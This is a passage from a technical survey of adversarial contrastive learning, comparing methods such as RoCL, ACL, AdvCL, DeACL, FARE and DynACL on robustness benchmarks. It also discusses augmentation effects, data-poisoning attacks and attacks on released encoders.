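Here $N$ is the number of negatives, $M$ the number of positives, $j$ runs over the positives, and $\pi$ is the chance that a random image shares the anchor's class. The known positives stand in for the unknown false negatives. With ten equal classes $\pi$ would be 0.1, but without labels someone has to guess its value.

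Yu and colleagues applied both changes to RoCL and to Fan and colleagues' AdvCL, which also draws on an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD were:

| Training loss | RoCL, clean | RoCL, robust | AdvCL, clean | AdvCL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.84% | 38.98% | 81.35% | 51.00% |
| Weaker positives | 87.63% | 41.46% | 82.37% | 52.33% |
| Harder negatives | 84.14% | 40.00% | 81.34% | 52.61% |
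| Both | 85.69% | 42.96% | 83.15% | 52.65% |

The weights matter more than the correction for false negatives. Without the correction, AdvCL with harder negatives scored 51.61% under PGD. Without the weights, it scored 50.01%, lower than with its original loss. The gains under PGD are consistent but modest.

### Choosing a target image

The right direction for an attack is least clear when a method has no negatives. SimSiam, for example, trains a network to make two views of an image similar, and holds one of the two vectors fixed at each step to prevent collapse. An attack that raises SimSiam's loss moves the attacked view away from its positive, but the loss does not favour any particular direction away from it.

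Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, give the attack a destination. Their method, TARO, picks another image in the batch and moves the attacked view toward it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \mathrm{sim}(x+\delta,\, x'))\big)$$

TARO chooses as its target $x'$ the image with the highest sum of two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the encoder's representations of that image and the original. The second is an entropy, computed as if the network's output were a list of class scores, which is meant to favour images near a boundary between classes. The published formula omits the entropy's minus sign, so taken literally it would favour images far from a boundary. For RoCL and ACL, TARO still pulls the representation toward the negatives, but it pulls it toward the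 target instead of pushing it away from the positive.

| Method | Attack during training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Away from the positive | 72.65% | 16.20% | 0.01% |
| BYOL | Toward a chosen target | 84.52% | 31.20% | 22.01% |
| SimSiam | Away from the positive | 71.78% | 32.28% | 24.41% |
| SimSiam | Toward a chosen target | 74.87% | 44.71% | 36.39% |
| RoCL | Instance-wise | 78.14% | 42.89% | 27.19% |
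| RoCL | Negatives and a chosen target | 80.06% | 45.37% | 27.95% |
| ACL | Instance-wise | 79.96% | 39.37% | 35.97% |
| ACL | Negatives and a chosen target | 78.45% | 39.71% | 35.81% |

Training with a targeted attack made the two methods without negatives much more robust to AutoAttack but barely helped the contrastive ones. With a target, SimSiam matched ACL and beat RoCL, so a method can train an encoder about as robust as theirs without using negatives.

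The BYOL baseline may be unfairly weak. Qi and Shah list the same untargeted attack for BYORL, an earlier method built on BYOL. Kim, Ha and colleagues had to write their own version of BYORL because no official code existed, and they note that the original experiments reached 37.88% robust accuracy with a ResNet-34 and ten attack steps. An untargeted attack can evidently train a fairly robust BYOL encoder under the right conditions.

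Most of SimSiam's gain came from having any target at all. Using a random image from the batch as the target raised accuracy under PGD from 32.28% to 42.85%, and choosing the target carefully added less than two points more. For RoCL, a random target added half a point. This fits the idea that SimSiam's attack lacked a direction, which negatives already provide in RoCL.

Kim, Ha and colleagues also present a theorem that targeted attacks produce larger perturbations. But the targeted attack in the proof maximises its distance from the target, while the one they run moves towards it. The proof also equates the size of a perturbation with how far it moves the representation. The argument for using targets therefore depends on the experiments.

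How the selection works is less clear than the claim that it finds confusing images suggests. For photographs of airplanes, a labelled classifier assigned about a third of the chosen targets to "ship" or "bird", the two classes it most often confused with airplanes, compared with the fifth expected from random selection among ten equal classes. The entropy score contributed little to robustness. Used alone, it gave 40.35% accuracy under PGD, less than a random target gave, while similarity alone gave 44.59%.

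A rule that picks similar images as targets will also pick many of the same class, which is the problem that motivated the search for better targets. Yet it trained a more robust SimSiam than random targets did. SwARo is designed to avoid same-class targets but doesn't account for distance, and it lost robustness. Whether the attack can reach its target may matter more than whether the target is from a different class, although no experiment here varies the two separately.

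### Moving away from a frozen output

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops the negatives and the target from the attack. Its method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder on clean images and freezes it. This teacher assigns every image $x$ a fixed vector $z(x)$. A second encoder, the student $f$, then learns to reproduce these vectors and to keep its output steady under attack.

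The attack looks for the pixels that turn the student's output furthest from the teacher's vector for the clean image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \cos\big(f(x'),\, z(x)\big)$$

The student then lowers

$$-\cos\big(f(x),\, z(x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),\, f(x)\big)$$

with $\lambda = 2$. The first term preserves what the teacher knows, and the second ties the attacked output to the student's own clean output, much as TRADES does for classifiers. DeACL's student has no projection head, so the attack works directly on the representation that later tasks use. By default the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so at first the attack may need a random starting point, as other attacks without negatives do.

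DeACL lets the attack move one cat's representation toward another's, and it treats movement in any direction as an error. This is stricter than a cat-and-dog classifier needs, but it also protects tasks that distinguish between individual cats.

Splitting the training also saves time. If contrastive learning takes ten times as many passes through the data as supervised learning, and attacks make each pass seven times slower, doing both at once takes 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training. Doing one after the other takes about 17 times as long.

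Zhang and colleagues compared DeACL with earlier methods on CIFAR-10. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, is included in the table because it turned out to matter:

| Method | Weight decay | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 0.000001 | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 0.000001 | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 0.0001 | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 12.60 |
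| DeACL | 0.0005 | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 0.45 |
| DeACL | 0.0001 | 80.21% | 52.39% | 43.26% | – |
| DeACL | 0.000001 | 81.88% | 40.45% | 34.77% | – |

DeACL has the highest robust accuracy at its best setting. With ACL's weight decay, however, it scored four points below ACL under AutoAttack, and with AdvCL's weight decay it scored less than a point above AdvCL. Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard the freedom to use a larger weight decay in the second stage as an advantage of the method. But the table can't show that moving away from a frozen output is a better attack than moving toward negatives.

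### FARE and its later use

DeACL's second stage can start from any pre-trained encoder. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies DeACL's loss to released encoders to make them more robust without repeating their pre-training.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, apply a simpler loss to CLIP, whose image and text encoders learned contrastively to match 400 million images with their captions. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes the image encoder $\phi$ to minimise

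$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|^2$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder, kept frozen. The attack moves the new encoder's output as far as possible from the original output for the clean image, and training brings it back. FARE thus matches the attacked image directly to the frozen vector. Zhang and colleagues had tried a cosine version of this single-term loss for DeACL and found it worse than their two-term loss.

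The squared distance has a practical purpose. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but many language models that process images take CLIP's vectors at their original length. Keeping both length and direction lets a developer swap in the robust encoder without retraining the language model. It also protects zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by comparing its vector with the vector $t$ of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

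$$|\cos(\phi(x),t) - \cos(\phi_0(x),t)| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|}{\max(\|\phi(x)\|,\,\|\phi_0(x)\|)}$$

The inequality holds for any pair of image vectors, so $\phi(x')$ can replace $\phi(x)$. If an attack barely changes an image's vector, the image's similarity to every phrase also barely changes, so a targeted attack gains no more than an untargeted one.

Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then tested the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images, on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. With the original encoder, the average score fell from 76.2 to 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With FARE trained against attacks of that size, it fell from 65.0 to 26.3. With TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP using ImageNet's labels, it fell from 55.2 to 24.0. FARE beat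 TeCoA by more on clean images than on attacked ones, as one would expect from a loss designed to preserve the original output.

FARE's loss needs neither captions nor negatives, and researchers have since applied it to encoders outside image classification. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses it for world models, which predict how a robot's surroundings will change after each action. An encoder turns the camera image into a vector, which a predictor then uses. The paper's targeted attack makes the encoder represent the current scene as a different one.

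On r2Dreamer, one of four world models tested, the attack at 16/255 made the model prefer a plan suited to the wrong scene in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Fine-tuning with FARE reduced this to 7% to 15%. Because FARE trains on untargeted attacks, this result supports the argument that keeping the output unchanged also blocks targeted ones. The protection was less complete on Cosmos 3, a large model tested on real robot data, where the attack still moved the representation noticeably at 4/255.

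Rathbun and colleagues found it important to fine-tune on images from the robot's own task, whereas ImageNet had been enough for CLIP. An encoder whose output changes little when one kind of image is perturbed is not necessarily as stable on another kind.

### With or without negatives

The evidence for negatives comes mainly from methods that learn the representation and its robustness at the same time. SimSiam gained 12 points under AutoAttack when its attack was given something to push the representation toward, which negatives provide automatically. Experiments with harder negatives also suggest that close negatives are the useful ones, since removing the extra weight on them lowered AdvCL's performance by more than its new loss had raised it.

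However, using negatives introduces false negatives and makes the perturbation depend on the other images in the batch. In a 2020 ablation by Kim and colleagues, an attack using only squared distance trained nearly as good an encoder as the contrastive attack at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues later tested negatives in the training loss more directly. When they added a contrastive term to the second stage of DeACL, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 45.31% to 34.18%, and clean accuracy dropped by eight points.

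These findings are compatible if negatives matter for arranging images in the representation space but not for keeping them in place. DeACL's teacher has already separated cats from dogs, so the student only has to keep each image near its assigned vector. Pushing images apart again can move them away from those vectors. SimSiam has no such fixed vectors because its reference changes as the network trains.

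The student's robustness does not depend much on whether its teacher was trained with negatives. With BYOL as the teacher, neither stage used negatives, and the student still reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Students of the two contrastive teachers reached 45.31% and 46.29%, while those of Barlow Twins and VICReg reached 41.31% and 43.65%. Contrastive teachers were somewhat better, but the spread among teachers trained without negatives was larger than the gap between BYOL and SimCLR.

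We can't rank all four remedies from the published numbers. In three of these studies, RoCL scored 38.98%, 39.54% and 42.89% under 20-step PGD on the same type of network and the same data, a spread as large as most of the gains the studies report. Running DeACL's second stage with TARO's targets and changing nothing else would isolate the effect of the attack's direction.

Choices other than the attack's direction may explain much of the difference between methods. RoCL, ACL and TARO train on strongly augmented views, while DeACL's second stage uses only small shifts and flips. When Zhang and colleagues switched that stage to strong augmentation, DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 6.93%, a larger change than any of these studies obtained by redirecting the attack.

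## How augmentations decide what counts as a positive

Strong augmentation nearly eliminated DeACL's robustness. Augmentation has so much influence because it defines the positive, and so determines which differences between images a contrastive encoder learns to ignore. A classifier learns this from labels. Brown and black dogs are both labelled "dog", so coat colour can matter little. A contrastive encoder must learn it from augmentations alone. If the two views of each photograph differ in colour, ignoring colour lowers the loss. If augmentation never turns a photograph upside down, the loss does not depend on whether the encoder represents an upside-down dog like an upright one.

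The choice of augmentations also affects the attack. A contrastive attack moves an image's representation away from that of its positive, which is whatever view the augmentations happened to produce. For a photo of a dog, the positive might be a green-tinted crop of the dog's head or a patch of grass beside the dog.

Learning to ignore augmentations does not teach an encoder to ignore adversarial perturbations. In one of the PGD tests that Çağatan and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less for all seven self-supervised encoders. Augmentations are random and change many pixels in a coordinated way, for example by shifting them all toward green, whereas an attack sets each pixel separately to do the most harm.

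### Cropping and colour distortion

Chen and colleagues tested which augmentations SimCLR needs by trying cropping, rotation, blanking out a patch, colour distortion, blur and an edge filter, alone and in pairs. ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, so training always involves cropping and resizing, which makes it hard to study any other augmentation by itself. The team therefore cropped and resized both copies of each photograph, then applied the augmentation under test to only one of them. This lowers accuracy overall but allows the augmentations to be compared.

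No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the network could match the two views almost perfectly. Combining two augmentations made the matching harder but the representation much better. Cropping with colour distortion stood out among the pairs.

Chen and colleagues suspect that when cropping is the only augmentation, a network can match two crops of one photograph by their colours, without recognising anything in them. Such crops usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart, so distorting the colours removes this shortcut.

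They also varied the strength of the colour distortion and trained supervised networks with the same augmentations. AutoAugment, in the last row, is a set of augmentations that other researchers found by searching for what helps supervised training.

| Colour distortion | SimCLR, linear probe | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 strength | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 strength | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 strength | 62.6% | 76.5% |
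| Full strength | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Full strength with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

Stronger distortion helped SimCLR but slightly harmed the supervised network. A supervised network already learns from labels what to ignore, so it benefits less from distorted training images, which also differ more from the images it will classify.

### What two views should share

More augmentation is not always better, even for contrastive learning. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, explain why in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one view reveals about the other. For a contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $K$ candidates,

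$$I(v_1; v_2) \;\ge\; \log K - \mathcal{L}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two views. Training lowers the loss and so raises this lower bound. An attack that raises the average loss reduces the bound by the same amount.

Tian and colleagues argue that the best views share only what the later task needs, an idea they call the InfoMin principle. If $x$ is the image and $y$ the label that a later classifier has to predict, the best views solve

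$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

If the task is to recognise animals and one view shows only grass, the two views share too little, and the encoder may lose information about the animal. Views with the same lighting and colours share too much, so the encoder keeps details that can mislead a classifier. The proof assumes an ideal encoder that keeps exactly the information the views share, which real encoders only approximate.

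Experiments supported the idea of an intermediate optimum. Tian and colleagues used two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph as views and varied the distance between them. As the distance grew, accuracy on later tasks rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels in each direction, and then fell. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at intermediate strengths of cropping and colour distortion.

The optimum depends on the task, since an encoder for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones can't afford to ignore colour. To show this dependence, Tian and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits moving across a background photograph. One view was a series of frames. The other was a single image that shared only chosen features with a later frame. They then tested how well a linear layer on the frozen encoder could identify the digit, the background and the digit's position:

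| What the views shared | Digit errors | Background errors | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Guessing among ten digits or ten backgrounds would give 90% errors. The encoder usually learned little about features that the views did not share, although digit errors still fell to 57.9% when the views shared only position. When the views shared all three features, the encoder learned mainly the background, which was enough to match the views. The encoder may therefore not use a feature even when the views share it.

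If an encoder matches views mainly by their backgrounds, an attack on the contrastive loss will mainly change how it represents backgrounds. This complicates any claim that the attack makes the encoder "confuse" two images. The harm to a later classifier depends on whether the classifier uses the features the attack changed.

### What strong augmentation does to the attack

In the gradient of NT-Xent, the attack's direction is $\bar v - v_+$, the weighted average of the negatives minus the positive. The anchor's vector $u$ moves along a sphere, so only the part of $v_+$ at right angles to $u$ has any effect. If the two views have similarity $s_+$, that part has length

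$$\sqrt{1 - s_+^2}$$

The length is 0.44 for two similar views with $s_+ = 0.9$, and 0.95 for two views that strong augmentation has made dissimilar, with $s_+ = 0.3$. In the second case, the push away from the positive is more than twice as strong relative to the pull toward the negatives. If the positive shows grass, the attack uses much of its budget making the anchor look less like grass, which may do little to hide the dog.

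The loss is also high before the attack begins. In the earlier worked example, the attack raised the loss from 0.49 to 1.74. Lowering the similarity of the views from 0.9 to 0.3 would raise it to 1.14 without any attack, about half the increase. When an encoder trains on such pairs, part of the loss it learns to reduce comes from the augmentation and not from the perturbation.

Some crops make the task impossible. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, point out that CIFAR-10 images of different classes can contain plain black or plain white regions. Small crops of a bird photograph and a cat photograph may both be entirely black. If one is the anchor and the other is a negative, their vectors are identical. The negative's share is then at least as large as the positive's, so the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69,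 whatever the network's weights.

Near-identical crops also cause trouble. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make two images identical if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16/255. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, under the mild augmentations of supervised adversarial training, no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are this close, so a classifier could in principle resist every attack on those images. When they applied contrastive augmentations 50 times to each training image, the smallest distance between classes was close to zero. Because a single pair among the 2.5 million views can determine that minimum, the result shows that such pairs exist but not whether they are common enough to matter.

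Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of positive matters to RoCL's attack. They aimed the attack away from either the original photograph or a second augmented view, then trained an encoder on each kind of attacked image:

| The attack moves away from | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 87.96% | 36.6% | 11.78% |
| A second augmented view | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |

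Kim and colleagues conclude that RoCL works well with either target, but the choice changed clean accuracy by more than four points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by almost four, in opposite directions. At 16/255, the original image was the better target. Neither target is better throughout the table, but the results do depend on how the positive is defined.

Contrastive augmentations also weaken supervised adversarial training, which uses no positives. When Kim and colleagues added RoCL's augmentations to TRADES, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 77.03% to 73.26% and its robust accuracy from 48.01% to 42.71%. They ran this test to show that augmentation did not explain RoCL's robustness, but the result also suggests that RoCL was robust despite its augmentations.

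### AdvCL: attacking the whole image

At test time, an attacker alters a whole photograph. RoCL and ACL train on attacked crops, often with distorted colours. Fan and colleagues considered this a mismatch, and in AdvCL they perturb the unaugmented image instead:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(t_1(x),\, t_2(x),\, x + \delta\big)$$

Here $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$ are two ordinary augmented views, and $\ell$ is a version of NT-Xent for more than two views. Each view serves as the anchor in turn, with all other views of the same photograph as positives. The loss takes a separate logarithm for each positive, so, unlike in RoCL's loss, the attacked image keeps its full influence even when it is far from the other views.

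AdvCL adds a fourth view that contains only the image's high-frequency part. A Fourier transform separates an image's slow changes across broad areas from its rapid changes, such as edges and fine texture. AdvCL removes the slow changes and turns the rest back into an image. Fan and colleagues use this view because earlier research had linked high-frequency detail to good accuracy on new images, and because attackers tend to concentrate their changes there. Treating this part as a positive should teach the encoder to represent fine detail consistently with the rest of the image.

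They compared several sets of views on CIFAR-10, using a linear probe and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255:

| Views in the loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two augmented views, one attacked | 77.07% | 42.12% |
| Two augmented views, both attacked | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Two augmented views, in clean and attacked versions | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Two clean augmented views and the attacked whole image | 80.17% | 50.19% |
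| Two clean augmented views, the attacked whole image and its low-frequency part | 79.83% | 49.51% |
| Two clean augmented views, the attacked whole image and its high-frequency part | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Most of the improvement came from the attacked whole image, which added at least 6.7 points of robust accuracy. The high-frequency view added only 0.26 points, although the abstract presents it as a main finding. Adding the attacked whole image also added an uncropped image to training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attack or the lack of cropping caused the gain. Adding a clean, uncropped image to the first version in the table would separate the two effects. RoCL's robust accuracy at 8/255 did not improve when the original image was the attack's target, so the attack on the whole image is the more likely cause.

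The other new part of AdvCL addresses the difference between telling photographs apart and telling classes apart. It works as follows:

1. Run every training image through an encoder that SimCLR has already trained on ImageNet.
2. Group the resulting representations into clusters with k-means, and use each image's cluster as a stand-in label.
3. During contrastive training, also train a linear classifier to predict these labels on images attacked to make it fail.

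AdvCL groups the images five times, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters, and trains a separate classifier for each grouping, because the number of classes in a later task isn't known in advance.

Adding clusters from all five groupings raised AdvCL's clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85% and its robust accuracy from 48.89% to 50.45%. Both gains were smaller than those from the whole-image attack. Robust accuracy was 50.12% with ten clusters alone and 50.09% with two, so the number of clusters need not match CIFAR-10's ten classes.

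AdvCL uses ImageNet, which makes it hard to compare with other methods. Fan and colleagues found that clusters from an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 worked nearly as well, giving 80.34% clean and 50.10% robust accuracy with ten clusters. But when Luo and colleagues retrained AdvCL with their own CIFAR-10 encoder, its clean accuracy was only 73.23%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%. The two teams measured robustness with different attacks, but that can't explain the seven-point difference in clean accuracy, so it remains unclear how much AdvCL depends on outside data.

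### DynACL: weakening augmentation during training

Luo and colleagues start from a conflict in adversarial contrastive training, which needs strong augmentation to learn to recognise objects without labels but weak augmentation to learn to resist attacks on ordinary images.

Their account of the first requirement relies on overlap between views. Whole photographs of two dogs may look very different, but small grey crops of their fur can be almost the same. Training pulls each crop toward the other views of its own photograph. Because the two crops have nearly the same representation, this also pulls the two photographs together. Over thousands of images, this groups dogs with dogs, although no label connects them. Weak augmentation leaves every photograph distinct and provides few such links. The black crops of birds and cats link photographs in the same way, but across classes, where it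 does harm.

Weak augmentation is needed because training images otherwise differ too much from test images. An encoder that resists small changes to grey, cropped images may not resist them on whole photographs. Luo and colleagues measured the gap between augmented training images and ordinary test images using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of images within two sets with the average similarity between the sets. The gap was six times as large for contrastive augmentations as for those used in supervised adversarial training.

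They also prove an upper bound on the test loss that grows with this gap, and conclude that a very large gap guarantees poor results. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the actual loss may be far below the bound, so the experiments are better evidence.

One remedy is to fix the augmentation strength at a moderate level. Luo and colleagues defined a strength $s$ from 0 to 1, where 1 is ACL's usual augmentation and 0 leaves only horizontal flips. Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.5 raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 41.79%, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training.

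DynACL changes the strength during training. At pass $t$ of $T$ through the data, it is

$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \Big\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 passes. The method starts from ACL's Dual Stream loss and shifts weight from its clean part to its attacked part as augmentation weakens:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1 + w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}, \qquad w = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(1 - s)$$

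The formulas give the following settings at three stages of training:

| | First 50 passes | Halfway | Last 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength $s$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Smallest crop, share of image area | 10% | 55% | 95.5% |
| Chance of colour distortion | 80% | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of turning grey | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Weight of the clean loss | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Weight of the attacked loss | 1 | 1.33 | 1.63 |

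DynACL gradually weakens its augmentations within a single training run, so by the end the encoder trains on almost complete photographs in nearly their original colours. DeACL also goes from strong to weak augmentation, but all at once, between two separate stages.

DynACL++ adds a short final stage to DynACL. DynACL keeps ACL's two sets of batch-normalisation statistics, and DynACL++ uses the statistics for clean images to sort the training images into clusters. It then trains a linear layer for 10 passes to predict the clusters and trains the whole network with TRADES for 25 more, using the statistics for attacked images. Both AdvCL and DynACL++ use clusters as stand-in labels, but DynACL++ needs no outside encoder and uses the clusters only in the final stage.

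With a ResNet-18, an ordinary linear probe and a budget of 8/255, the results under AutoAttack were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 77.90% | 26.12% | 42.93% | 8.72% |
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 45.34% | 15.68% |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 73.23% | 37.46% | 37.58% | 15.45% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 45.73% | 19.25% |
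| DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 52.26% | 20.05% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.23% | 58.98% | 23.27% |

DynACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.4 points higher than ACL's. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower, but the final stage restored that loss. The extra robustness required no additional computation. On one graphics card, ACL took 32.7 hours, AdvCL 105 and DynACL++ 30.3.

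The final stage helps even without the schedule, raising ordinary ACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.62% to 43.24%. Adding the schedule raised it another 3.2 points. With the weights of the two losses held constant, DynACL++ reached 44.81%, which suggests that weaker augmentation and the changing weights each account for about half of the 3.2 points. The split is approximate, because Luo and colleagues also report 40.76% for a constant schedule, lower than the 43.24% for ACL with the final stage. DynACL also borrows two techniques from BYOL, but removing them lowered robust accuracy by only 0.12 points.

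The last part of the schedule matters little. Holding augmentation strength at 0.3 for the final 300 epochs gave 45.89% robust accuracy, about half a point less than letting it continue to fall.

Changing the augmentation during training has a smaller effect when there are no attacks. In *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Zhu and Yu (2023) trained MoCo v2 more often on the augmentations whose views were hardest to match. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 77.5% to 78.61%. Unlike DynACL, this method doesn't steadily weaken augmentation, so it isn't a direct control, but the smaller gain fits the view that strong augmentation mainly hurts robustness.

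### The remaining gap to supervised training

Luo and colleagues describe DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to beat supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 0.23 points higher, too small a lead to mean much with one reported value per method, and its clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 3.2 points lower and its clean accuracy 6.7 points lower. These results suggest that by March 2023, label-free pre-training had roughly matched basic supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

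The supervised baseline also varies between studies by more than this lead. Fan and colleagues measured 42.22% for supervised adversarial training with a linear probe on CIFAR-10, four points less than Luo and colleagues. Against that baseline, AdvCL with its ImageNet encoder was already slightly ahead in 2021, at 42.57%. Luo and colleagues used a carefully tuned baseline, so their comparison is more demanding. When they fine-tuned the supervised network further on attacked images, it reached 48.96%, 2.5 points above DynACL++ with a linear probe.

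Pre-training without labels is more clearly useful when labels are scarce. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images, DynACL++ reached 47.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Supervised adversarial training, which can't use the unlabelled images, reached 29.21%. On CIFAR-10 with labels for 1% of the images, DynACL++ reached 46.95% after further training with true and guessed labels, and ACL reached 45.65%.

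Pre-training also helps when all the labels are available. Starting from DynACL's weights and fine-tuning the whole network on attacked images gave 50.54% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points more than fine-tuning the supervised network. Starting from ACL's weights gave 49.46%, so most of DynACL's large advantage over ACL under a linear probe disappeared once labelled adversarial training could change the encoder.

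### Averaging over augmentations as a defence

Augmentation can also serve as a defence after training. Because a contrastive encoder gives different views of an image similar representations, Kim and colleagues proposed classifying several random views and combining the results. The predicted class is

$$S(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\, l_c(f(t(x))) \,\big]$$

where $t$ is a random augmentation, $f$ the encoder and $l_c$ the linear layer's score for class $c$. In practice, the method draws a number of views, averages their representations and classifies the average. A perturbation that depends on the exact position or colour of certain pixels might fail on most of the views.

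Averaging improved accuracy only slightly. It raised RoCL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.40 points, to 84.11%. It raised accuracy against perturbations computed on a different, supervised network by 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.43 points at 16/255.

An attacker who knows about the averaging can adapt to it. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient for one version of the image, and that gradient may be wrong for the random views that the classifier draws next. The attacker can instead draw $n$ augmentations, compute the gradient through each and follow the average:

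$$g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(t_i(x), y\big)$$

Expectation over transformation finds a single perturbation that works on most views. It reduced the accuracy of RoCL with averaging to 33.24% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Kim and colleagues describe the result as still reasonably robust. But without averaging, RoCL kept 40.27% accuracy under ordinary PGD at the same perturbation budget. If the two attacks were otherwise comparable, averaging lowered RoCL's accuracy under attack by seven percentage points. Random crops may explain the drop, since many cut away part of the object and leave the classifier less evidence to counter the perturbation.

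### Perturbing training images

An availability attack alters images before publication so that networks trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. One such method, unlearnable examples, adjusts the images to minimize a classifier's training loss. The classifier can easily predict the labels from the added patterns, so it learns little about the images' content.

SimCLR's augmentations defeat most patterns of this kind. For example, a pattern that depends on colour disappears when SimCLR turns a view grey. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found that SimCLR still reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 after training on unlearnable examples with a budget of 8/255, compared with 91.3% on unaltered images. When they computed the perturbations through contrastive augmentations, accuracy fell to 52.4%. Greyscale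 conversion had the largest effect of the augmentations they applied alone at contrastive strength, reducing SimCLR's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 79.4% for colour distortion and 88.7% for cropping.

Poisoning SimCLR does not strictly require contrastive augmentations. Another method, adversarial poisoning, uses adversarial examples as training images. With perturbations made using only supervised augmentations, it reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 48.4% when the perturbations targeted a particular wrong class and to 41.5% when they did not. Adding contrastive augmentations lowered these figures to 39.1% and 32.3%.

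## Attacks on released encoders since 2022

Since 2022, researchers have also studied attacks on encoders whose weights are final and public. The attacker downloads the weights, computes a perturbation and uses it against systems that other people have built on the same encoder. In adversarial contrastive training, by contrast, the trainer uses perturbations to train the encoder and discards each one after a single weight update.

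An attack on a released encoder must work on images and classifiers the attacker has never seen. If someone has fine-tuned the encoder, the attack must also work on the altered weights. Researchers call these attacks downstream-agnostic, where "downstream" means whatever someone builds on the encoder.

### What the attacker knows

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible attackers. The first has both the encoder and its pre-training images, as the company that trained it would. The second has the encoder but not the images, and uses an unrelated "surrogate" dataset instead. The third has neither, and computes the perturbation on a different encoder in the hope that it transfers to the target. None of them knows the downstream task, its images or its classifier.

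Access to the encoder still gives an attacker a large advantage. If a developer freezes the encoder and trains only a small classifier on top, the attacker already has almost all the weights in the finished system.

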